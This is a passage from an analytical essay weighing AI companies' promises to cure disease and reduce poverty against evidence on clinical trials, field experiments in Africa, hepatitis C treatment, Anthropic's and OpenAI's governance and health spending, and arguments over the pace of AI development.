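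AI companies can collect more data. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* reports that Anthropic has built its own laboratory and that Xaira, which designs drugs with AI, switches off single genes in cells to learn what each one does. This work should fill some of the gaps in biological knowledge. But checking a protein design in the laboratory still takes weeks, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. Xaira's Marc Tessier-Lavigne told SynBioBeta that he doesn't expect to get a drug candidate by "pushing a button anytime soon".

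Ricks's other reason is that "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent", meaning that trials take the most time. At the average pace, a drug that entered phase 1 in December 2026 would win approval in mid-2037, after Amodei's decade ends in November 2036. For Amodei's prediction to come true, the cures would have to be in trials already, or trials would have to become much faster.

Amodei argues that trials of very effective drugs can be much faster. This is partly true, for a reason that statisticians can state exactly. Suppose a trial compares a drug with a placebo. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual standard of evidence, each group needs about

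16 × (σ / δ)²

patients, where σ is how much patients vary and δ is the size of the effect. In the rentosertib trial, changes in lung capacity varied by roughly 180 ml from one patient to another. Researchers would need about 37 patients in each group to detect an effect of 119 ml, but only 9 or so to detect an effect twice as large. Doubling the effect cuts the number of patients to a quarter.

Imatinib, a pill for chronic myeloid leukaemia, entered its first human trial in June 1998 and won FDA approval in May 2001, less than three years later. Druker, Talpaz and colleagues (2001) reported that blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients on the higher doses in that trial. If AI designed many drugs as good as imatinib, the ten-year average would be a poor guide to how long their trials and approval would take.

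But δ and σ don't determine how long each patient has to stay in the trial. Doctors could see imatinib working within weeks because they could count leukaemia cells in a blood sample. Prevention trials for Alzheimer's disease would still take years, for the reason Teslo gave, unless researchers found an early sign that reliably predicts who will develop it. Imatinib also had an unusually easy target, since a single abnormal protein drives the leukaemia it treats. Most cancers have several causes and can evolve to resist a drug that blocks one of them.

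So the reply works well for some cancers and genetic diseases, but badly for slow diseases and prevention. Marcus quotes Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer-drug company and thinks a realistic goal is to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease that people live with, as they now do with HIV. That would not eliminate cancer, but it would save many lives.

### Has AI reduced poverty?

About 2.3 billion people lived in extreme poverty in 1990, and about 831 million did in 2025, according to *The end of progress against extreme poverty?* (Roser, 2025). The number fell by about 42 million a year on average. Most of the decline came before chatbots existed, as China, India and other Asian economies grew. Statisticians keep revising poverty estimates, so the World Bank's earlier figure of 817 million for 2024 doesn't show that poverty rose between 2024 and 2025.

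Progress has slowed sharply. On current trends, Roser expects 793 million people to be extremely poor in 2030, a fall of less than 8 million a year, and he expects the number to rise after that. This is because most of the people who remain extremely poor live in countries whose economies have hardly grown, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The forecast would change only if these countries grew faster, which AI could in theory help with.

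Nobody has measured AI's effect on global poverty, and the effect would be very hard to separate from everything else that affects incomes. Field experiments are more informative because researchers can give AI to some people and not to others.

### Experiments in Africa

In a five-month study of 640 small-business owners in Kenya, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave half of them an AI business adviser on WhatsApp that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2024). The other half received a standard business guide. On average, the adviser had no effect on revenue or profit.

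Entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing well did just over 15% better with the adviser, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse, a difference that the average doesn't show. The researchers suggested that the struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems. Whatever the reason, free advice from a capable model widened the gap between the two groups, and a programme against poverty should narrow it. GPT-4 is now an old model and a better one might give better advice, but an owner with no savings would still find it harder to act on.

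Results from schools are more encouraging. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated an after-school programme in Nigeria in which secondary school students used Microsoft Copilot to practise English for six weeks. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with those of students who weren't in the programme, enough for an average student to overtake about 9% of their classmates. When questions on digital skills and AI were included, the gain was 0.31 standard deviations, which the researchers equate to 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling.

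That comparison reflects how little students learn in an ordinary year as much as it reflects Copilot's effect. Teachers also supervised the sessions, and the other students got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from extra study time. The same caution applies to a study in Ghana, where Henkel and colleagues (2024) found that about 1,000 students who spent an extra hour a week with Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, gained 0.37 standard deviations over eight months. Still, few schools in either country could afford to hire human tutors for everyone, so it hardly matters to a student whether the gain came from the software or the extra hour. It matters more whether the gains last and lead to better-paid jobs, and neither study ran long enough to measure that.

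In Kenya, OpenAI worked with Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics, on a tool that warns clinicians about possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with or without the tool. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report feeling better afterwards. Many people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so a real benefit could be hard to detect, but the study did not show that fewer errors led to better health.

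The most direct use of AI against poverty may be the modest job of identifying who should receive cash aid. During the pandemic, the government of Togo wanted to send cash to its poorest citizens but had no good list of who they were. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, estimated people's wealth from satellite images and patterns of phone use. Their method wrongly excluded 4% to 21% fewer poor people than the government's other options, which were based on where people lived. A complete register of households would have done better, but Togo didn't have one. The program was close to the guaranteed income that Popper recommended. AI helped choose who received the money, which came from the government and donors.

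### Who uses AI in poor countries?

Fewer people use AI in poorer countries, which limits how many people it can help directly there. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports that in late 2025, about 25% of working-age people in the richer countries of the Global North used generative AI, compared with 14% in the Global South, and that the gap was growing.

The average for the Global South includes middle-income countries such as India and Brazil, so it probably overstates use among the very poor. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated in *Facts and Figures 2025* that 23% of people in low-income countries were online, compared with 94% in high-income countries. Anthropic's September 2025 *Economic Index* report shows a similar pattern, with Nigeria using Claude about a fifth as much as would be expected from the size of its working-age population.

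People can still benefit from AI that they don't use themselves. A farmer can get an AI-generated weather forecast by text message, and a mother can take her child to a clinic where the nurse uses AI. Such programmes seem more likely than a free chatbot to reach the poorest people, though someone has to pay for them and run them.

### Could AI close the route out of poverty?

AI might also make it harder for poor countries to grow. Almost every country that has escaped mass poverty quickly, from South Korea to China, did so partly by moving people from farms into factories. A country with low wages could start by making simple products such as clothes for export, then learn to make more valuable things. Factories could employ millions of people with little schooling.

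The economist Dani Rodrik (2016) showed in *Premature Deindustrialization* that growing out of poverty through manufacturing had been getting harder well before the current AI boom. In Western Europe, manufacturing's share of jobs peaked at incomes of about $14,000 per person, in 1990 dollars. In India and many countries in sub-Saharan Africa, it seemed to peak at about $700. Rodrik attributes this to both trade and labour-saving technology. Better robots would make the problem worse, because low wages stop being an advantage if a machine in Ohio can sew a shirt for less than a worker in Ethiopia.

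Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that AI could undo some of the gains that poor countries have made. It may reduce the need for labour, these countries' most abundant resource, while the profits go to the few countries and companies that own the technology. Rich countries can tax the winners to compensate their own workers, but they have no obligation to compensate a textile worker abroad. The same worry now applies to call centres and back offices in India and the Philippines, where they had looked like an alternative to factories.

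The evidence on how earlier robots affected poorer countries is mixed. *Robots and reshoring* (Faber, 2020) found that robots in American factories had reduced employment in parts of Mexico that exported to the United States. *Robots, tasks, and trade* (Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers, 2023) found that industries in rich countries bought more from poor countries after adopting robots, because they produced more and needed more parts and materials. Both effects can be real, and the balance between them depends on whether a country supplies the industries that use robots or competes with them.

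Future robots may be able to do a much wider range of work than those in either study, which would weaken the more hopeful result. But cheap AI could let a small firm in a poor country use expertise that only large companies can afford today. The Kenyan experiment gives some reason to expect this for firms that are already doing well, but not for the poorest.

### A cure that most patients never got

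If AI does produce the cures, what happens next could resemble the case of hepatitis C, which scientists have already learned to cure. The virus slowly damages the liver and can cause cancer. Since late 2013, doctors have had pills that cure more than 95% of patients, usually in about 12 weeks and with few side effects.

The WHO's *Global Hepatitis Report 2024* estimated that 50 million people still had hepatitis C in 2022, nine years after the pills arrived, and that about 240,000 died of it that year. Only 36% of infected people knew they had it, and only 20% had been treated.

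At first the obstacle was price. Gilead, the American company that sold the first of these drugs, sofosbuvir, charged $84,000 for a course in the United States. Generic manufacturers now sell a course for less than $60 in many poor countries, though patents kept generics out of some middle-income countries for years. Today, finding patients is often harder than paying for the pills. People can carry the virus for decades without symptoms, so a government has to test millions of people who seem healthy to find the ones who need treatment.

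Egypt once had one of the highest rates of hepatitis C in the world, partly because health workers had reused needles in an earlier campaign against another disease. The government negotiated low prices, encouraged local companies to make generics, and tested almost 50 million people in seven months in 2018 and 2019 (Waked et al., 2020, *Screening and Treatment Program to Eliminate Hepatitis C in Egypt*). Identifying and curing each patient cost about $130. The share of Egyptians with the virus fell from around 10% to 0.38% in little more than a decade.

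Egypt had the same pills as other countries, but it also had a president who wanted the campaign to succeed, a World Bank loan and enough clinics to carry it out. Countries that failed to treat their patients already knew how to do it, so the marginal return to intelligence, in Amodei's terms, was low. Software could help a health ministry plan a testing campaign but couldn't get the finance ministry to fund it.

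New knowledge could still help. There is no vaccine against hepatitis C. If AI helped invent one, a health worker could protect a child with a few injections instead of finding and treating an infected adult decades later. Amodei makes the same point about malaria, and he is right that some inventions are much easier to deliver than others. But a vaccine would not help most people who already have the virus, and pills that could cure them have been on the market for more than a decade.

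## Does the promise constrain what the companies build and spend?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both started to spend large sums on medicine, including on some work that an ordinary investor would turn down. The promise of cures may therefore have changed a few decisions, but it hasn't visibly changed the biggest ones. Neither organisation's legal purpose mentions disease or poverty, and health gets a very small share of their spending.

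### What the law requires

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that Delaware law allows to pursue a public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic says in its S-1 that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. That benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

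Anthropic's charter could have been more specific. Delaware's statute defines a public benefit as a positive effect or the reduction of a negative one, and its examples include medical and economic effects. A company could write "to reduce deaths from cancer" into its charter, which would give its directors a goal they could fail to meet. Anthropic chose a purpose it can serve by developing AI responsibly, even if no one uses the AI to cure a disease.

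Even that broad purpose would be hard to enforce. Only stockholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance these interests, and in a listed company they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Judges will accept almost any decision that directors made with good information and no conflict of interest. The company must report to stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. Anthropic could publish figures on disease in those reports, but the law doesn't require it to.

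Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) describes both companies as "theoretically bound" to put their missions above profit, but adds that nobody thinks they operate that way. Anthropic's obligation is weaker than that even in theory, because its directors have a duty to balance the two and can put profit first in any particular case. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock because of the company's legal status. A discount would mean that those investors expected the mission to cost them money, but not necessarily that the money would go to medicine.

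The Long-Term Benefit Trust is better placed than any patient or small investor to hold Anthropic to its purpose. It elects a majority of the company's directors and can remove them, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic says they should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Medicine isn't on the list, but in 2025 the trustees included Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative and Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, who both ran charities that deliver health programmes in poor countries. Trustees like these could choose directors who would notice if Anthropic neglected malaria, but they couldn't order the company to pay for a malaria trial.

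Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by a writer on AI, says the founders can also overrule the Trust if the employees join them (Mowshowitz, 2026). Changing a Delaware charter normally requires approval from the board and a majority of the stockholders' votes. The founders could therefore block an outsider's attempt to add a health target to the charter. They could also add one themselves if the board agreed.

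The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control of OpenAI's commercial company when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, so in principle it could insist on directors who would reserve a tenth of OpenAI's computing power for medical research. But almost the same people sat on both boards at the time of the restructuring, so the Foundation's board would mostly have been instructing its own members.

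The OpenAI Foundation says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can step in if a charity abandons its mission, but a mission this broad is very hard to abandon. Curing disease appears in one of the Foundation's three initial programmes, "Life Sciences and Curing Diseases", rather than in the mission itself. The board could shrink a programme much more easily than rewrite the mission.

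A public purpose doesn't seem to be necessary for health spending either. Alphabet, which founded Isomorphic Labs, is an ordinary corporation.

### Where the money goes

The table compares the known sums, which differ greatly in size. Its first two rows come from Anthropic's amended S-1, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

| Item | Amount | What it covers |
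| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases | $895.4 billion over about two decades | Nearly all computing and infrastructure |
| Anthropic's revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | All products |
| Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio | About $400 million in stock, according to media reports | Tools for drug development |
| OpenAI Foundation's initial pledge | $25 billion | Health and protection against AI's risks, together |
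| OpenAI Foundation's grants approved in eight months of 2026 | $1 billion | All programmes |
| OpenAI Foundation's grants for health data | More than $125 million | Public datasets for medical research |

Anthropic's commitments average about $45 billion a year over twenty years. The reported price of Coefficient Bio is less than 1% of that yearly amount, or a little over two days of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic confirmed the purchase but wouldn't comment on the price, according to a Reuters story carried in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026).

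This comparison is slightly unfair to Anthropic, because the same computers train models that biologists use, and nobody can say what share of the cost of training a general model counts as medical. Spending that exists only because of medicine, such as on biologists and laboratories, is a more useful measure. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, told Reuters that his field was already one of the company's biggest investment areas by headcount and resources. That would be good evidence for the constraint account if it came with a figure. Without one, life sciences could still be far behind the company's largest areas.

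Customers mostly use the models for things other than curing disease or ending poverty. Anthropic (2025) announced in September 2025 that Claude Code, its programming tool, was bringing in more than $500 million a year, roughly a tenth of the company's sales at the time. Many other customers were using Claude for programming through their own software. Anthropic's Economic Index report from the same month found that computing and mathematics made up about 36% of the use of the company's chatbot, and all the sciences together about 7%. These figures are more than a year old, and the company's revenue has since grown about twelvefold, so the proportions may have changed.

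The largest charitable item in Anthropic's accounts is $2.0 billion of non-cash charges, recorded in the third quarter, for a programme that matches donations. That is five times the reported price of Coefficient Bio. The item has no stated connection with medicine, though some of the money may well buy vaccines or cash transfers for poor families. But donors usually choose the causes when a company matches gifts, so the total doesn't show how much Anthropic itself wants to spend on ending disease or poverty.

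OpenAI's main health spending comes from its Foundation, which has promised far more than it has given. *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026) reports that in October 2025 the Foundation pledged an initial $25 billion to health and to technical protection against AI's risks, but doesn't give the split between them. The Foundation gave away only about $41 million that year, almost all of it in unrestricted grants to 208 American nonprofits for community work and wider access to AI. 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元* reports that by December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million. At that pace, approving $25 billion would take almost 17 years, but the pace has been rising steeply, so it will probably take less time.

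The grants are well chosen. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) explain that AI can make discoveries in parts of mathematics without new data, but that many medical breakthroughs will need more observations of the world. They argue that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. Critics of Amodei's timetable pointed to the same shortage of data, which the Foundation is paying to reduce.

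The University of North Carolina received about a third of the money, $40 million, according to ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026). Its researchers work on vaccines tailored to each patient's cancer. Vaccine designers now sequence a tumour and predict which of its proteins will appear on the surface of its cells, where the immune system can find them. The university will measure these surface targets directly in hundreds of tumours, test how strongly the immune system reacts to them, and publish the results for anyone to use.

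Another grant goes to CTD Commons, which will try to acquire and publish the regulatory files of failed drugs, including animal tests and correspondence with the FDA that scientists rarely see. A third project, OpenADMET, will collect data on how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules, and hold open competitions to predict it. Mahajan and Trefethen say that drugs often fail in trials because these properties are hard to predict. Better predictions would probably help most in the first phase of trials.

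Poverty gets much less attention than disease. Amodei's forecasts for poor countries were mainly about economic growth, which neither the Foundation's health grants nor Anthropic's drug programme addresses. The Foundation's grants to American community groups may well help poor Americans, but few of them live on less than $3 a day. Poor countries could eventually benefit if the open datasets lead to cheap treatments and someone delivers them, but that would be a side effect of a health programme.

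### Anthropic's drug programme

Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it would run its own drug programmes. Kauderer-Abrams said it would do preclinical work in areas that drug companies didn't find financially attractive. By July, the company had also launched Claude Science, a workspace for researchers, and was giving grants for research on rare diseases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena* (2026). In September it confirmed that it had built a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area, which a spokesperson said wasn't specifically for drug discovery.

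Anthropic described its first results in *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026). Its own programmes include treatments for rare forms of muscular dystrophy that affect children. It gained two of these when it acquired Mithril Medicine, Cody Tranbarger's one-man biotechnology company, according to 龙 in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！*. Tranbarger had used Claude to coordinate contracts, deliveries and experiments at 11 outside laboratories. In under 18 months he took one treatment from an idea to tests in mice, with encouraging early results. Anthropic thinks a human trial could begin in late 2028 at the earliest.

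Anthropic also worked with six outside organisations, and some of the gains were in chemistry. Over about ten weeks, BigHat Biosciences tested about 1,010 variants of its candidate drugs with Claude's help, and the best bound to their targets more than ten times as tightly. Divergence Labs used Claude, working almost by itself, to design about 35,000 antibodies to treat food allergies in a month. Early screening found three better than the standard drug at pulling IgE, the antibody behind allergic reactions, off immune cells.

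Other gains were in paperwork. Manufacturing chemists at the drug company Enveda had been spending up to 75% of their working hours on documents. In a test on 1,061 pages, Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and seven they had missed. Human review time fell from over 25 hours to under three. Claude also drafted a regulatory document in four hours, which usually takes people about three months.

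The companies chose what to measure, and faster drafting doesn't mean that regulators will decide sooner. Still, every drug has to go through these steps, so by Popper's test of direct means the work is much closer to patients than training a larger model in the hope that medicine will benefit. It is also good for business, because drug companies are customers and Anthropic learns from its own programmes how to sell to them. The muscular dystrophy work is stronger evidence for the constraint account than the partnerships, because few people have the disease and a company interested only in profit would probably have put the same staff to work on software.

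### AI that builds the next AI

Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI and each improved version does that work better. On his reading, Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

"Core" is Mowshowitz's judgement, but Anthropic does describe the process as well under way. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that its models write a large and growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research", including its safety research. Rijo found that the amended version adds a statement that Anthropic "may imminently" reach the point its safety policy defines as dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI. Both passages appear among the risks, where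 lawyers tend to list anything that might go wrong, but a company has little reason to tell investors that something may be imminent if it expects to wait years.

Someone who believes Amodei's essay can defend this plan as a way of curing disease. If a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" will cure cancer, the company should build it as soon as it safely can, and AI that improves itself may be the quickest way. But on Mowshowitz's reading, the reason Anthropic gives investors is competition, and a company with no interest in curing disease could make the same plan for the same reason.

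AI research suits AI unusually well because a model can write a program, run it and get the result within hours. In Mahajan and Trefethen's contrast, it is closer to mathematics than to biology. A model could become superb at designing its successor, but experiments on ageing in mice would still take months. Skill at AI research should help with planning experiments and analysing data, but it won't carry over in full, so a company that wanted cures above all would need to build up its biology research at the same time. Anthropic has begun to do that, on a far smaller scale.

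### Would a company bent on cures build general AI?

Sceptics argue that a company whose real aim was to cure disease would build more tools like Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, their best example. AlphaFold solved a specific problem in biology and won its makers a Nobel Prize, but it can't hack a power station or do an accountant's job. The final training of the 2020 version took about 11 days on 128 processor cores, which is trivial compared with the commitments in Anthropic's S-1.

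Newport makes a broader version of the argument in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He points out that many of the most impressive AI systems, including those that study proteins and drive cars, have very little to do with large language models, the technology behind Claude and ChatGPT. Slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore leave much of AI's progress unaffected. He also thinks the companies could build useful products from language models without pursuing superintelligence, which he doesn't believe they can create. The argument about medicine doesn't depend on that belief, because superintelligence could be possible and still be a roundabout way to treat Alzheimer's disease.

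The first reply is that a specialised tool does only one job. AlphaFold can't find flaws in a trial plan, draft an application to a regulator or keep track of 11 laboratories. Drug development involves hundreds of such jobs, and nobody would build a separate AI for each one. AlphaFold also needed the Protein Data Bank, and few other collections are like it. Anthropic's results support this reply fairly well, since Tranbarger and Enveda both used a general model for work that no protein predictor could have done.

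General and specialised tools also work well together. BigHat combined Claude with an automated laboratory that was already designed for improving molecules. DeepMind built AlphaFold, the most successful specialised tool, while it was trying to build general intelligence. These cases suggest that a developer can pursue both, though it still has to decide how to divide its money between them.

Timing also affects which strategy produces more medical progress. Suppose a specialised team makes one unit of progress a year for ten years. A general developer makes none for four years while it improves its AI, then works faster than the specialists for the remaining six. To come out ahead, it must make more than 10 units in those six years, which requires a speed-up of about 1.7. With the tenfold speed-up that Amodei forecasts, it would make 60. If clinical trials and slow experiments held the speed-up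 to 1.5, it would make only nine. The choice between the two strategies therefore depends heavily on how much intelligence can speed up medicine, which Amodei and his critics already dispute.

The second reply is that programming tools and office assistants earn far more than protein predictors, and the profits can pay for cures. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a CNBC report that Anthropic had revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, all of it equity in OpenAI or rights to its shares. The foundation's $25 billion pledge is more than three times what Isomorphic has raised in total. A company that made only medical software seems very unlikely to endow a charity on this scale.

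This reply is reasonable, but so far it rests mostly on money that the companies haven't spent on health. A developer can always say that one more year of growth will make the eventual gift larger. The Foundation also has a stake in OpenAI's growth. It is supposed to restrain OpenAI when its mission requires it, but any restraint that lowered the value of OpenAI's shares would leave less for Alzheimer's research. Anthropic concedes in its S-1, as Turner quotes it, that cultivating AI's wider benefits partly conflicts with "the natural incentives of a for-profit company". If the revenue is for cures, the share that goes to medicine ought to rise as the company grows, and Anthropic could publish that share every year.

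### Which decisions did the promise change?

Anthropic's work on rare childhood diseases and the Foundation's funding of public data both look different from what commerce alone would have produced. OpenAI's competitors can use that data as freely as OpenAI can.

Even in these cases, the promise may not have caused the spending. According to the Reuters story, Amodei's father died of a disease only a few years before a cure arrived. Someone with that history might both talk about curing disease and pay biologists to work on it, without the talk influencing the spending. Alphabet's investment in Isomorphic followed from AlphaFold's success, and Hassabis would probably have wanted to use AlphaFold to make medicines whatever he had told the public.

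The best evidence that the promise itself had an effect is Anthropic's apparent concern about people's doubts. In August 2026, Amodei wrote that the best way for AI companies to win over sceptics was to cure cancer (박, 2026, *앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될 것*). One of Reuters' anonymous sources said that Anthropic wanted results before its staff and the public lost faith that AI's benefits justified its costs. If the source is right, publicly promising cures put pressure on the company to produce some. On the constraint account, a promise should work this way, although the company's motive would be to protect its reputation.

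That pressure hasn't yet reached human trials, the slowest part of the process. Anthropic helps Bristol Myers Squibb plan clinical trials, but as of September 2026 it had not taken on any of its own. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5.0 billion on computing power rented at short notice, enough to pay for at least five of the large osteoporosis trials that investors now avoid because of their cost. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so it could afford such trials. If its first muscular dystrophy drug enters trials in late 2028 and takes the average time, regulators will approve it in 2039. Amodei told investors that four much more common diseases would become relics of the past by the end of a decade that finishes more than two years before then.

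## Does the promise of cures argue for speed or for caution?

If AI will end most disease, each year of delay will mean deaths that it could have prevented. Anyone who believes Amodei's forecasts therefore has a reason to hurry. They also have a reason to be careful, because no one would benefit from the cures if a disaster killed everyone. Which reason is stronger depends mostly on how much safer a delay would make AI.

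### The cost of waiting

The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote "The Costs of Caution" (2023), a short essay about calls for a moratorium on AI development, after a man on Twitter objected that people with terminal illnesses couldn't wait through one. Piper thought he deserved a proper answer. About 150,000 people die every day, she wrote, and sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths.

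Piper argued that AI able to do the work of top biomedical scientists would add the equivalent of hundreds of millions of them to the tens of thousands the world already has. So people who expect a cure for cancer by 2200 should, she argued, see a good chance of getting one within years of such AI arriving. Her grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought that hastening AI might be their best chance of living more than a few more years.

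She still wanted to slow down, because the risk of an irreversible catastrophe seemed too high. She also pointed out that the hopes and the fears rest on the same belief, that AI can become far more capable than people. Anyone who promises a cure for every disease therefore can't easily dismiss the dangers as science fiction.

### A worked example

About 62 million people die each year and about 8.2 billion are alive, according to UN estimates. Suppose AI could prevent 60% of those deaths. A year's delay then costs about 37 million lives. Extinction would cost 8.2 billion, so the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by 37 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.45 percentage points. In general, a delay is worthwhile if

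reduction in extinction risk > (s × D × d) / N

where s is the share of deaths that AI could prevent, D is the number of deaths a year, d is how many years late the cures arrive, and N is the number of lives that extinction would cost.

A year of safety work has to remove a little under a twentieth of the chance of extinction if that chance is 10%, and almost half of it if the chance is 1%.

| Assumptions | Cost of a one-year delay | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
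| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 37 million lives | 0.45 points |
| AI could prevent 30% of deaths | 19 million lives | 0.23 points |
| AI could prevent 90% of deaths | 56 million lives | 0.68 points |
| Cures arrive only three months later | 9 million lives | 0.11 points |
| Count years of life instead of lives | 560 million years | 0.17 points |
| Count 100 billion future people | 37 million lives | 0.03 points |

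If every cure reached patients ten years after the AI arrived, which is roughly how long trials and review take now, delaying the AI by a year would push every cure back by a year. That would still lose 37 million lives, only later. Fewer lives would be lost if something other than AI were holding up the cures. For example, if there were already a long queue for clinical trials, AI that arrived a year late might delay cures by only three months.

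Many of the people AI would save are old, while extinction would also kill children, so the row for years of life assumes that each person saved gains 15 years and that the average person alive has 40 years left.

Counting future people changes the answer most. People born in 2200 will have the cures whether they arrive in 2035 or 2036, so the number of lives lost to the delay stays at 37 million. But none of those people will exist if humanity dies out first. The last row assumes 100 million births a year for 1,000 years. Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying* (2026) reports that the UN expects the population to peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then shrink. Even a shrinking population would add up to a huge number of people over the centuries.

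The many people who doubt that failing to create someone harms that person can ignore the last row. Popper, who refused to sacrifice one generation for later ones, would probably ignore it too. Even so, a cut of 0.45 points is easy to achieve if AI is quite dangerous and a year of work makes it noticeably safer. People who want to hurry have to deny one of those two conditions or argue that delay would create new dangers.

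### Bostrom's case for moving fast

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced many people to the idea that superintelligence could destroy humanity, has also written the most detailed case for accepting that risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

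His first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x is below about 97%.

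This threshold depends on AI stopping ageing, which is a much bigger promise than curing cancer or Alzheimer's disease. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33%. Few people want to wait forever to build superintelligence. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, seem to favour building it after a very long delay.

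So Bostrom goes on to ask how long to wait. In his simplest model of timing, the risk falls at a steady rate as safety research advances, and people should launch once it reaches

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the annual death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. The best wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, waiting barely reduces the risk, and if it improves very quickly, a short wait is enough. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%, so the threshold is about 19% and the best wait is about eight months.

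But an annual death rate of 2.5% is far too high for this purpose. It would mean about 205 million deaths a year, over three times the real number, which Bostrom gives as 170,000 a day. He chose the rate because it produces an average of 40 more years of life. That average combines a low death rate now with a much higher one when today's young people are old, but the harm from waiting another year depends on how many people will die in that year. With the actual death rate of about 0.76%, the threshold drops to 6% and the wait in the example grows from eight months to about 11 years. The wait would be slightly shorter in practice because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. Bostrom's more elaborate models start from the same 2.5%, so they probably understate the best wait too.

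Those models also distinguish the time before superintelligence is ready from a pause after it is ready but before people use it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months of that pause, when researchers can study the real system, and to slow down after a year or so. He therefore often favours what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching superintelligence quickly and then pausing for months or a few years.

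The plan works only if someone can stop at the right moment. Bostrom says that leading developers are only a few months apart, which leaves any one of them little room to pause alone. He adds that a pause could backfire if research moved to less careful countries or into the military, or if a brief moratorium became permanent.

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. This is convincing for a rich patient with terminal cancer, but less so for the poor, since most people with hepatitis C still hadn't received the cure nine years after it went on sale.

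Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, introduced Bostrom's paper to his newsletter readers by writing, "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*). Bostrom's conclusion is more guarded. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and he considers only the interests of people alive today. He told a reader that he wouldn't argue that this restriction is correct or that it reflects the view he would endorse overall. His 2003 paper showed that very long delays could be best if future people count and waiting makes extinction less likely.

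### Why caution might save more patients

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that accepting a few percent of risk could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also warned that it would be rational for selfish people who want to survive to accept even more. A 60-year-old executive who hopes to live for centuries therefore has a personal reason to launch AGI earlier than would be best for a child.

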